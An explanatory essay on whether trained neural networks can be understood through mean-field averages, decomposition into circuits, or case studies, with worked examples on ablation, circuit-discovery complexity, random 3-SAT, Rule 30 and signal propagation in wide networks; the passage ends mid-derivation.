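# Can neural networks be understood through approximations, or only case by case?

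## What it means to understand a neural network, and three ways to try

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple, repeated operations and a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the function, a body of data and a measure of error. A procedure called training then sets the numbers by adjusting them until the error is small. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, can have billions or even trillions of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out all of them, and every intermediate value the model computes on a given text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, and adds that the numbers are still not an explanation.

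*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that neural networks are hard to understand because their parts interact in complex ways, not because any part of the process is hidden. Researchers have tried to get around this complexity by averaging over many neurons, by splitting a network into simpler parts, or by working out one behaviour in one network at a time. Each method leaves out some information, and how much that matters depends on what one wants to know.

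### A network small enough to read

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two neurons in the middle and one output. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and, in one common design, replaces a negative total with zero. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. Here the first neuron has weights 1 and −1, the second has −1 and 1, and the output adds the two neurons with weights 1 and 1:

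$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The six weights are the network's parameters, which stay fixed from one input to the next. Real networks usually also add an adjustable constant to each neuron's total, and these constants are parameters too. The values $h_1$ and $h_2$ are activations, which change with the input. They are 3 and 0 for the input (5, 2), and 0 and 3 for (2, 5). The output is 3 in both cases because the network computes the gap between the two input numbers.

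Training could have found these weights. Suppose the output weight on $h_1$ started at 0.5. On the input (5, 2) the network then returns 1.5 where the right answer is 3, a squared error of 2.25. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as a parameter changes, and for this weight it is −9, so a larger weight means a smaller error. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its gradient:

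$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the error (usually called the loss) and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. With $\eta = 0.01$, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.59 and, if the other five don't change, the output rises to 1.77. A real training run changes all the parameters at once and repeats the step over a huge number of examples. In each example, a language model has to guess the next word of a text.

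### Transformers

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. What happens next is easiest to follow in the description by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running total, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

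$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \;\leftarrow\; x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

MLP layers and attention layers alternate. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is made of ordinary neurons like the ones above and works on each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions using several heads that run in parallel. For the current token, each head divides weight among that token and all earlier ones, takes the weighted average of vectors computed from them, and adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's stream.

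Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" earlier and has just reached the word "Aunt" again. A head that puts most of its weight on the earlier "Sally" carries information about it to the current position, where it can raise the score of "Sally" as the next token. One computation determines where the head takes information from and another determines what it copies, so an analyst can study them separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

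Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the stream's final value is exactly the sum of one contribution from each component. This makes it appealing to study the components separately, but their contributions have to share relatively few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Their analysis covered models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they reported far less success with MLPs.

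### Features, circuits and ablation

Much of the vocabulary for describing what is inside neural networks comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of a network that classifies images. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Zoom In* treats each feature as a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The paper also proposes that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which it calls universality, and it labels all of these ideas speculative.

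Their best-documented feature is a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. The group used their account of how these neurons work to write a set of weights by hand, and the handwritten version behaved much like the original. Most later claims about features have been tested less strictly. But the same network also had a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this are why a feature is defined as a direction.

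The six-parameter network has such a direction. For every input, $h_1 - h_2$ equals $x_1 - x_2$, so the two neurons together carry the signed difference between the inputs, which neither carries alone. The network doesn't use this difference. Replacing the activations (3, 0) with (0, 3) reverses its sign but leaves the output at 3. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against concluding that a large model's computation depends on some information just because an analyst can read it off the activations.

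Researchers intervene on a network to find out what its computation depends on. Ablation means removing or overwriting a part, most simply by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. With $h_1$ set to zero, the small network returns 0 for (5, 2) but still returns 3 for (2, 5), so the first neuron matters when the first number is larger. The test is conclusive here because the network has so few other parts. In a large model, other components can partly make up for the missing one. Even a clear effect shows only that a part matters, not what it does.

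Circuits in language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Most work now uses the word for any subset of a model's components that is responsible for one behaviour, whether features, neurons, attention heads or whole MLP layers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters. When the units were heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, or 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. When the units were single neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for a typical example. Because the results depend on the unit, Hu and colleagues seem right to treat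 the choice of unit as a hypothesis that needs its own test.

### Three things that "understanding" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as more precise control and better network design. The definition is sensible for an engineering field, but it combines predicting, explaining and changing a network, and researchers can do one without the others.

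Prediction here means a researcher's claim, made in advance, about what a network will do. Machine learning also uses the word for a network's own output, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) carefully distinguishes the two senses. A researcher's prediction need not involve mechanism. Someone who has noticed that the small network returns the gap between its inputs can predict every output without looking inside.

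An explanation by mechanism has to get the intermediate steps right as well. The rule "find the smaller number and subtract it from the larger" always gives the correct output, but the network computes two differences and zeroes the negative one, without ever finding the smaller number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement on the steps explanatory faithfulness. Only an explanation that gets the steps right would have let someone predict the result of the ablation above.

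Another goal is to change models deliberately, by editing them, steering them, or building the next one differently. This can work with limited knowledge. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accepts that an account of a circuit has practical value if it allows reliable intervention, even without proof that it matches the model's real computation, but cautions that this standard invites people to claim success on easy substitutes. A successful edit is also weak evidence for the explanation behind it. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have had strong evidence that a concept was in one part of a language model, yet altered the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part.

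*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) holds that no explanation of a network is correct independently of a purpose. But once a researcher fixes the behaviour, the inputs, the kind of explanation allowed and the measure of error, how well an explanation does is an objective question, not a matter of taste.

### Averages, parts and single cases

City traffic roughly illustrates the three approaches. A planner can work with averages, such as cars per hour and typical speed, and assume that each driver responds to the overall density of traffic rather than to particular cars. The drivers' behavior also produces that density, so the two have to be consistent. Alternatively, the planner can describe the morning's traffic as a sum of streams, such as commuters, school runs and deliveries, and treat the rest as error. Or she can go to the one junction that jams every weekday morning, find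 the lorry that blocks it while unloading, and have it moved.

Averages preserve totals and typical values but not information about individual cars. They work well when drivers are more or less interchangeable, but badly when a truck breaks down on the bridge. The equivalent for networks is the mean-field approximation, which replaces the interactions among many neurons with their average effect on each one. The small network gives a crude example of both outcomes. Its average activation is 1.5 for both (5, 2) and (2, 5), and doubling it gives the correct output each time, although the average doesn't show which number was larger. If the output weight on $h_2$ is changed to −1, the network returns the signed difference, 3 or −3. The average activation is still 1.5 for both inputs, so it no longer determines the output. Theories of wide networks avoid this failure because they average over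 richer quantities than activations alone, but they may still lose information that the output depends on.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, explain that worry by comparing a brain with a gas. Temperature and pressure can summarize a gas because its atoms are all alike and have short memories. Brain cells may each be unique and carry a memory that goes back to birth, so they doubt that a comparable summary of the brain exists. Researchers would have to measure whether trained artificial neurons are more like atoms or brain cells. A theory can also be right about one property of a network without explaining another. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a theorem about very wide networks whose features hardly change may explain why training converges but not how features form.

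Decomposition, the reductionist approximation, keeps a list of parts and the size of each. It discards the remainder and often the interactions between parts. For example, a plain sum of traffic streams leaves out how the school run slows deliveries. How harmless it is to discard the remainder depends on what it contains, because the average error can be small even when the remainder includes what matters most.

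A case study keeps the causal detail, but its findings may not apply to other cases. It also takes a lot of work. Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, mostly in a single vision model. If universality holds, some of that effort carries over to other networks, so much of the value of case studies depends on a claim that its own proponents called speculative.

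### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training that predicts aggregate quantities. They call it learning mechanics and compare it to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which studies features and circuits, to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three kinds of work to be necessary, with mechanistic interpretability connecting the other two.

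The comparison with physics and biology is an analogy, not evidence. Proponents of a theory use it to reply to the objection that microscopic theories miss a model's high-level behaviour, but they base their case on other material, such as solvable models and regularities that recur across networks. Physics and biology fit together because of facts about matter that chemists and biologists took a long time to establish, and nobody has established the corresponding facts for neural networks.

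The levels do not even match neatly across papers. Simon and colleagues roughly equate theirs with the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to study any computing system: its physical implementation, its algorithm, and what it computes. This puts learning mechanics at the level of implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use Marr's scheme, but they think essentially everything is already known about a neural network's implementation, since it consists of matrix multiplications on known hardware. A reader who took the comparison literally could conclude from one paper that the physics is finished and from the other that it has barely begun. Both papers can be right, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi are describing a finished network and Simon and colleagues are describing how training produces one.

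The analogy does give a reason to ask, for each property of a network, whether an approximation suffices or one must look at the individual network. There is little reason to expect the same method to both predict the average error of a planned training run and explain why one model copies one name from earlier in a text. Eight cases bear on the question. Five test approximations, and in the other three, engineers changed how they build or train models based on incomplete knowledge of mechanisms. If a full explanation were possible, relying on approximations and incomplete knowledge would be largely a matter of convenience, but some researchers argue that it is not possible.

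## Why a full explanation of a trained network may be out of reach

Researchers who doubt that anyone will fully explain a trained network mean different things by "explanation". Some mean equations that one can solve. Others mean a list of the neurons behind a behaviour, found by a method that works on any network, or a text short enough for a person to understand. Still others mean any shortcut for working out what a network does without running it. An argument against one kind of explanation may not apply to the others.

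### Solvable theories and 3-SAT

Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) describe an "explainability paradox" in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*. Suppose something like Schrödinger's equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, described every trained transformer. Theorists would have good tools for solving it because it would be linear. But a transformer would then be equivalent to a linear model, and machine learning researchers have studied linear models extensively without coming close to a transformer's performance. Ringel and colleagues therefore find it hard to believe that such a theory exists.

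Schrödinger's equation is linear, yet solving it exactly for a large number of interacting particles is far beyond any computer, so the difficulty doesn't quite come down to linearity. The argument works better in terms of computation. If a theory gave a transformer's exact outputs with much less computation than running the transformer, engineers could use the theory instead. That would mean today's networks waste most of their computation. Nobody has ruled this out, but companies have good reason to look for such savings.

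Physicists who study complex systems have faced this problem before, and Ringel and colleagues illustrate their way out with a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three entries, such as

$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)\;\land\;(\lnot x_1 \lor x_3 \lor x_4)$$

Every variable is either true or false. The first clause holds if $x_1$ is true, $x_2$ is true or $x_3$ is false. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes all the clauses hold. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. 3-SAT is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge number of other problems, for which nobody has found one in decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

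Now suppose a computer generates the formulas at random, picking three variables for each clause and negating each one with probability 1/2. For large formulas, the ratio of clauses to variables then predicts almost perfectly whether a solution exists. Nearly every formula has a solution when the ratio is below about 4.27, and almost none does when it is higher. The theory avoids the paradox because it describes the whole population of formulas without solving any of them.

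Even here, the obvious average gives the wrong threshold. Any particular choice of values satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with $n$ variables and $\alpha n$ clauses has, on average,

$$2^n\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha n}$$

solutions. For large formulas this average shrinks to zero only if $\alpha$ is above about 5.19. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 4.5, the average is about $10^{40}$ solutions, yet almost every formula has none. A tiny minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pulls the average up. To get 4.27, physicists used methods from the theory of disordered magnets that follow the typical formula.

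The threshold also doesn't predict whether a formula built on purpose has a solution. For example, the eight clauses that cover every pattern of negation for three variables can't all hold. A formula with 1,000 variables and only these eight clauses therefore has no solution, even though its ratio of clauses to variables is just 0.008. Trained networks are not random draws either. Ringel and colleagues note that engineers have selected them to cope with complex tasks, which makes them more like biological systems than physical ones. A theorist who wants to average over networks therefore has to specify a population and check that real networks are typical of it. The population could be, for example, all the networks that one training recipe produces from different random starting weights. Ringel and colleagues also warn of theories whose "solutions" are equations that may take more computation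 to solve than training the network.

In reply to the demand for a complete explanation, Simon and colleagues argue that a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. They want a theory that deliberately leaves out detail and accurately predicts the average case, even if it guarantees nothing about the worst case. Such a theory suits someone planning a training run, but it is little help with a single answer from a single network, just as the ratio of clauses to variables is little help in deciding whether a particular formula can be satisfied.

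### The search for circuits

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit, meaning the set of heads, that produces a certain behaviour. Each of the 144 heads is either in the circuit or out of it, so there are $2^{144}$ possible circuits, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A computer that tested a trillion per second would need roughly $7 \times 10^{23}$ years to test them all.

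A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. If each head added a fixed amount to the score of the right answer, the best subset would be the heads with positive amounts, and a researcher could find it with 144 measurements. But heads interact, and one may matter only when another is missing. The researcher therefore needs to know whether some method can always avoid most of the search.

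For several exact versions of the problem, the answer is almost certainly no. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed networks made entirely of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a unit. Their theorems therefore don't cover attention heads, though they do bear on the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers. They call a set of neurons $C$ a sufficient circuit if, on its own, it gives the same output as the whole network $M$:

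$$C(x) = M(x)$$

A local circuit has to do this for a known input or a finite set of them, while a global circuit has to do it for every possible input. In the two-neuron network that computes the gap between two numbers, $h_1$ alone is a sufficient circuit for the input (5, 2), because $h_2$ is zero there. On (2, 5), $h_1$ alone returns 0 but the network returns 3, so a global circuit needs both neurons.

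The table gives some of the results that Adolfi and colleagues proved.

| What the researcher asks for | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons whose activations, copied from a run on another input, bring that input's output with them | NP-complete | NP-hard |
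| A limited set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be indispensable to it | Fast | Open |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Fast | Open |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed answers are easy to check. Finding a local sufficient circuit is one such problem, because one can check a proposed circuit by running it on the input and comparing its output with the full network's. A global circuit must agree with the network on every input, which no single run can confirm, so even checking one is hard. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to explain why a circuit can look faithful on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

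Finding a sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow or the researcher wants only a very small circuit. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which makes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ possible sets of five. Trying every set takes a number of steps roughly equal to the number of neurons raised to the power of the circuit's size, and the theorems imply that, for any general method, the exponent is likely to grow with the circuit's size.

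Allowing the circuit to be slightly too big doesn't make the search fast either. For the problems in the first four rows, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, and fast methods that can come within any percentage of it that the user chooses. They also ruled out three kinds of method that rely on chance or occasionally make mistakes. These results assume, as such results usually do, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

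The fifth row shows how much computation a weaker requirement can save. A researcher starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time until the output changes, which takes at most one run per neuron. The neurons left just before that step form a sufficient circuit, which breaks without the neuron whose removal changed the output. The circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal. They think that a well-known automated method, which removes components one by one when the effect is small, mostly finds circuits of this kind. That would explain its interesting results on some tasks, as well as the superfluous parts and the failures on new inputs.

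These theorems concern the worst case, so they may not apply to the networks that people actually train. A typical hardness proof takes a type of puzzle already known to be hard and shows how to build, for each puzzle, a network whose circuits encode the solutions. Any method that worked on all networks would therefore solve all the puzzles. There is no obvious reason why training on text or photographs would produce such a network. 3-SAT is NP-hard, yet random formulas well below the threshold are easy to solve, and modern solvers handle many very large formulas from industry. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one could translate some local circuit problems into this form and run the same solvers on them.

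They defend worst-case analysis because too little is known about trained networks to justify a milder assumption, and they take the mixed record of existing methods as a sign that real networks are hard too. This is plausible but far from certain, since bad methods or a bad choice of unit would produce the same record. The choice of unit made a large difference in Li and Subramani's experiments. Nobody has found a measurable property of networks that shows where circuit discovery becomes hard, as the ratio of clauses to variables does for random satisfiability problems.

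The definition of a sufficient circuit is also stricter than most researchers need, because the circuit has to match the network's output exactly. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work. The theorems also don't rule out proofs about a particular circuit, though a guarantee for one circuit in one network is much more limited than a fast method for all networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for instance, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

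### The length of an explanation

A more intuitive objection is that the networks are too big. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could hold in mind might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If such compression were possible, the article argues, engineers could probably have made the model itself far smaller. It cites a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have solved that problem long ago.

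Almost no terabyte file has a kilobyte description that singles it out, because there are $2^{8 \times 10^{12}}$ possible terabyte files and only $2^{8000}$ possible kilobyte texts. This only partly supports the claim that a full explanation of a trained network may be out of reach, because trained networks are not arbitrary files and an explanation doesn't have to let anyone rebuild the network.

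In one sense, a trained network already has a short description. Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. They conjecture that brains, too, may be far easier to understand through the rules of development and learning than through what those rules produce. The code is short because the training data supply everything else. Code, data and random starting values together determine the weights, but someone who has all three still can't say what the network will do with an unfamiliar photograph without training the network and testing it on that photograph.

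So a short description may not be an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point with a zip file, which is smaller than the original but no easier to understand. They regard explanations as compression that helps people understand, and hold that a network that generalises must contain some structure to compress. For example, a pendulum's motion is regular, so its equation and starting position can replace an endless list of its positions. How much of a language model is regular in this way is an empirical question, and comparing file sizes cannot answer it.

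The weakest premise is that an explanation must fit in a kilobyte of short-term memory. Nobody keeps all of cell biology in short-term memory, and biologists look up the part they need. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) thinks neural networks should be a good deal easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He also points out that biologists are not put off by their task. The comparison is persuasive about experiments, which researchers can repeat exactly and at any point in the network, but less so about design, because people wrote the training code and gradient descent found the weights. A closed system can also be hard to analyze. A 3-SAT formula, for example, can be hard to solve even though every part of it is visible. Potts accepts that current methods may not deliver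 the explanations people need.

Potts also describes a more careful version of the size argument, in which faithful explanations grow with the systems they describe until they are too complex to be useful. Researchers could test this by measuring how long an explanation must be to reach a fixed accuracy in increasingly large models. So far the evidence is thin. AI Frontiers points to a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers needed months to find a group of components involved in one task. These components performed less well when the task's format changed slightly. The result is discouraging, but a single study can't establish a trend. And if universality holds, Simon and colleagues expect behaviour that many networks share to have a simpler description than any single network.

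AI Frontiers makes a stronger argument about exceptions. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual inputs that no simple rule covers, and the article argues that a compressed account will lose these cases and that many of the risks lie in them. The reply about maps does little to answer this, since the exceptions are part of the detail that an approximate theory leaves out. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will fail in many special cases and ask that it come with a clear statement of where it applies.

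The article recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which the article's writer helped develop. Its main evidence is that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model needs most of its size, unless the removed layers were handling the rare cases. The evidence also doesn't show that patterns across many neurons preserve the exceptions better than circuits do.

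### Concepts that people may not have

A long explanation divided into manageable pieces would still fail if people could not understand the pieces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network relies on it and no amount of effort or translation would let humans understand it. People can learn new concepts, so an unfamiliar concept is not necessarily alien. If a network's important computations depend on many alien concepts, mechanistic interpretability will fail however good its tools become.

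Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the assumption that humans can understand the important behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence. The strong form says they can understand everything important for that behaviour, and the weak form says they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form essential to the field and say that a convincing argument against it should make researchers reconsider what they work on. They don't argue that either form is true. Nobody could prove or refute the principle for now, because it applies to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class" that they leave for future work to define.

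Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory, but this lends little support to the analogous idea that minds above some threshold can explain each other. Imitating a system takes much less than understanding it. A person could run GPT-2 small with pencil and paper. At one multiplication per second, its 124 million parameters would take about four years for each token, and the person would get the right token without understanding why the network produced it.

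The weak form also depends on how one measures "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using variance explained, the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that an account captures. By that measure, an account could score 99 per cent while every dangerous exception sat in the last 1 per cent, so weak optimism and the objection about exceptions could both be right. A researcher who studies a single behaviour can assume less than either principle does, because only the concepts behind that behaviour have to be understandable. Olah and colleagues rebuilt curve detectors by hand, which shows that some concepts in a network are understandable.

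### Computation without shortcuts

The last argument starts from cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change together according to a fixed rule. Write 1 for black and 0 for white. In the automaton known as Rule 30, the new colour of cell $i$ is

$$a_i' = a_{i-1} \oplus (a_i \lor a_{i+1})$$

where $\lor$ gives 1 if either cell is 1, and $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is. Starting from a single black cell, the colours of the middle cell run 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and go on without any visible pattern. If the rule just copied each cell's left neighbour, one could say at once where the black cell would be after a million steps. For Rule 30 nobody has found a comparable shortcut to the middle cell's colour. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is, in effect,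 to go through all the steps.

Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), applies this idea to training. He simplifies neural networks in stages, first connecting each neuron only to its neighbours and then replacing continuous numbers with discrete rules. In one of the simplest versions, every position in a grid follows one of a few cellular-automaton rules. Training changes the rule at a randomly chosen position and keeps the change unless the result gets worse. These systems still learn the target behaviour, but Wolfram usually finds that they do it through an intricate arrangement that happens to work, with no mechanism a person would recognise.

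The experiments show that learning does not need the special features of neural networks, and that a search can succeed without producing anything intelligible. Wolfram goes further and links both machine learning and biological evolution to computational irreducibility. In his view, irreducibility gives training a rich supply of possible behaviours and also rules out a general account of how the result works. His publisher summarises the idea as learning by "sampling complexity". Applying these findings to language models requires assuming that large networks trained on human text find similarly haphazard solutions to those in the minimal models.

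This may not hold for networks trained on text and images, which are full of regularities. A network that exploits those regularities may end up with more orderly internal parts than a small grid trained to produce an arbitrary pattern. The handwritten curve detectors also count against the strongest version of the claim, though they don't show that most of a large model is equally orderly.

Irreducibility would also affect some predictions more than others. A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token, so running it is a practical way to find out how it responds to one text. Irreducibility would matter more for claims about all possible texts, or about a long conversation in which every output becomes part of the next input. Even then, an irreducible process can have predictable averages. Over long runs, about half of the cells in the middle column of Rule 30 are black, so one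 can predict the proportion without knowing the colour of any particular cell.

### What the arguments exclude

Two of the four arguments rule out something specific, under assumptions most researchers would accept. If today's networks are not hugely inefficient, no theory will give their exact outputs with a small fraction of the computation. No fast method will find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network if NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The size argument makes a one-paragraph explanation of a whole language model very unlikely, though few people in the field are trying to write one. Wolfram's argument depends on how orderly large networks are inside, which we can't determine from his minimal models.

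A theory may still predict the average behaviour of a population of networks even if no member has a simple description. Networks trained in practice may have circuits that are easier to find than the worst case suggests, and a researcher may fully explain one behaviour without explaining the rest. The objection about exceptions applies to all three possibilities, and only measurements on particular networks can show how much it matters. Averages are the easiest place to start because theorists can calculate them exactly for very wide networks.

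## Wide networks described by the average effect of their neurons

Physicists first used averages in this way to explain magnets. In the Ising model, a standard simplified magnet, each atom sits on a grid and points either up ($s = +1$) or down ($s = -1$). A pair of neighbours lowers the energy by $J$ if they point the same way and raises it by $J$ if they point opposite ways, so neighbours tend to line up. Heat disturbs this alignment, and above a critical temperature the magnetisation $m$, the average of $s$ over all the atoms, is zero.

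An exact calculation has to follow all the atoms at once, because each affects its neighbours and they affect theirs. A shortcut that goes back to the French physicist Pierre Weiss in 1907 replaces an atom's $z$ neighbours with $z$ copies of the average atom. The atom then feels a pull of $zJm$, whatever its real neighbours are doing. At temperature $T$, measured in units of energy, it points in direction $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{zJms/T}$, which makes its average direction $\tanh(zJm/T)$. But this atom is like all the others, so its average has to be $m$ as well:

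$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{zJm}{T}\right)$$

This is a self-consistency equation, meaning that the average that acts on each atom must equal the average the atoms produce. It can be solved by guessing $m$, computing the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. On a square grid ($z = 4$) at $T = 3J$, a first guess of 1 gives 0.87, then 0.82, and the values settle at about 0.78. If $T$ is $zJ$ or higher, the only solution is $m = 0$, so the predicted critical temperature for the square grid is $4J$.

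The exact critical temperature, which Lars Onsager calculated in 1944, is about $2.27J$. At $T = 3J$, the approximation predicts strong magnetisation, but the model has none. It fails because an atom that points down makes its neighbours more likely to point down, and the average doesn't capture the resulting patches. For a single line of atoms, the approximation predicts a critical temperature of $2J$, but the line doesn't magnetise at any temperature above zero. The approximation is more accurate for a cubic grid, where each atom has six neighbours. It predicts $6J$, and the true value is about $4.5J$. It becomes exact when every atom interacts equally and very weakly with all the others.

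In *Mean field sequence* (2026), Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan think neural networks can resemble this last case, because a neuron typically connects to every neuron in the next layer.

### Random weights and the strength of a signal

The easiest wide network to describe is an untrained one. A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its inputs, before the neuron replaces a negative sum with zero. In an untrained network the weights are random numbers with mean zero, so the pre-activation is a sum of many independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian distribution as the number of terms grows. The variance is then enough to describe how strongly the neurons in a very wide layer respond to a given input.

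Suppose that each layer has $N$ neurons, that each weight has variance $s/N$ and that the neurons have no added constants. Call the variance of the pre-activations in one layer $q$. Half of them are negative, so replacing negatives with zero halves their mean square to $q/2$. A neuron in the next layer adds up $N$ of these values, each multiplied by a weight of variance $s/N$, so its variance is

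$$q' = N \cdot \frac{s}{N} \cdot \frac{q}{2} = \frac{s}{2}\,q$$

Small differences in $s$ have large effects in a deep network. Over 50 layers, $s = 1.8$ shrinks the signal to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent, of its original strength, and $s = 2.2$ multiplies it by about 117. Only $s = 2$ preserves it. Gradients scale the same way as they pass back through the layers during training, which is why engineers commonly start such networks at $s = 2$.

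The argument also works for two inputs at once. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that the covariances in one layer determine those in the next, so a theorist can calculate them layer by layer without knowing any individual weight. With $s = 2$, two inputs whose pre-activations are uncorrelated in the first layer have a correlation of about 0.32 in the second and 0.49 in the third. The correlation approaches 1 in later layers, so before training, a very deep network of this kind treats nearly all inputs alike. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, which makes the random network a Gaussian process.

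The essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits Radford Neal with the result for one hidden layer in 1994. Two groups extended it to deep networks in 2017 and 2018. Researchers at Google Brain studied how signals travel through random networks and called their work mean-field theory. Around the same time, other researchers gave the same name to a theory of training.

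Real layers have finite width, and the resulting error builds up with depth. In a 50-layer network with $s = 2$ and 10,000 neurons per layer, the standard deviation of the final $q$ is about 16 per cent of its mean. With 100 neurons per layer, it is about three times the mean. The rule still gives the right mean, but a typical network keeps less than a third of its signal while a few amplify it enormously. Those few raise the mean above the typical value, as a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions do in random 3-SAT. Simon and colleagues accordingly list the ratio of width to depth among the quantities that theorists hold fixed when they study networks without a residual stream.

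### Why the output scale decides whether features change

A network's features come from training, so a theory of random weights can only be a start. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which neuron $i$ has input weights $w_i$ and an output weight $a_i$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N^{\gamma}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, \phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $\phi$ is the neuron's nonlinearity, such as the function that replaces negative inputs with zero. Theorists have mostly studied the exponents $\gamma = 1/2$, which divides the output by $\sqrt{N}$, and $\gamma = 1$, which divides it by $N$. These choices lead to very different infinitely wide networks.

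At the start the output weights have random signs, so the terms in the sum largely cancel. Training moves all the neurons in directions that reduce the error, and these changes add up. The gradient for one neuron contains the factor $N^{-\gamma}$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves its weights by about $\eta N^{-\gamma}$. That movement passes through the factor $N^{-\gamma}$ again on its way to the output, and there are $N$ neurons, so the output changes by about

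$$\Delta f \;\sim\; N \cdot N^{-\gamma} \cdot \eta N^{-\gamma} = \eta\, N^{1-2\gamma}$$

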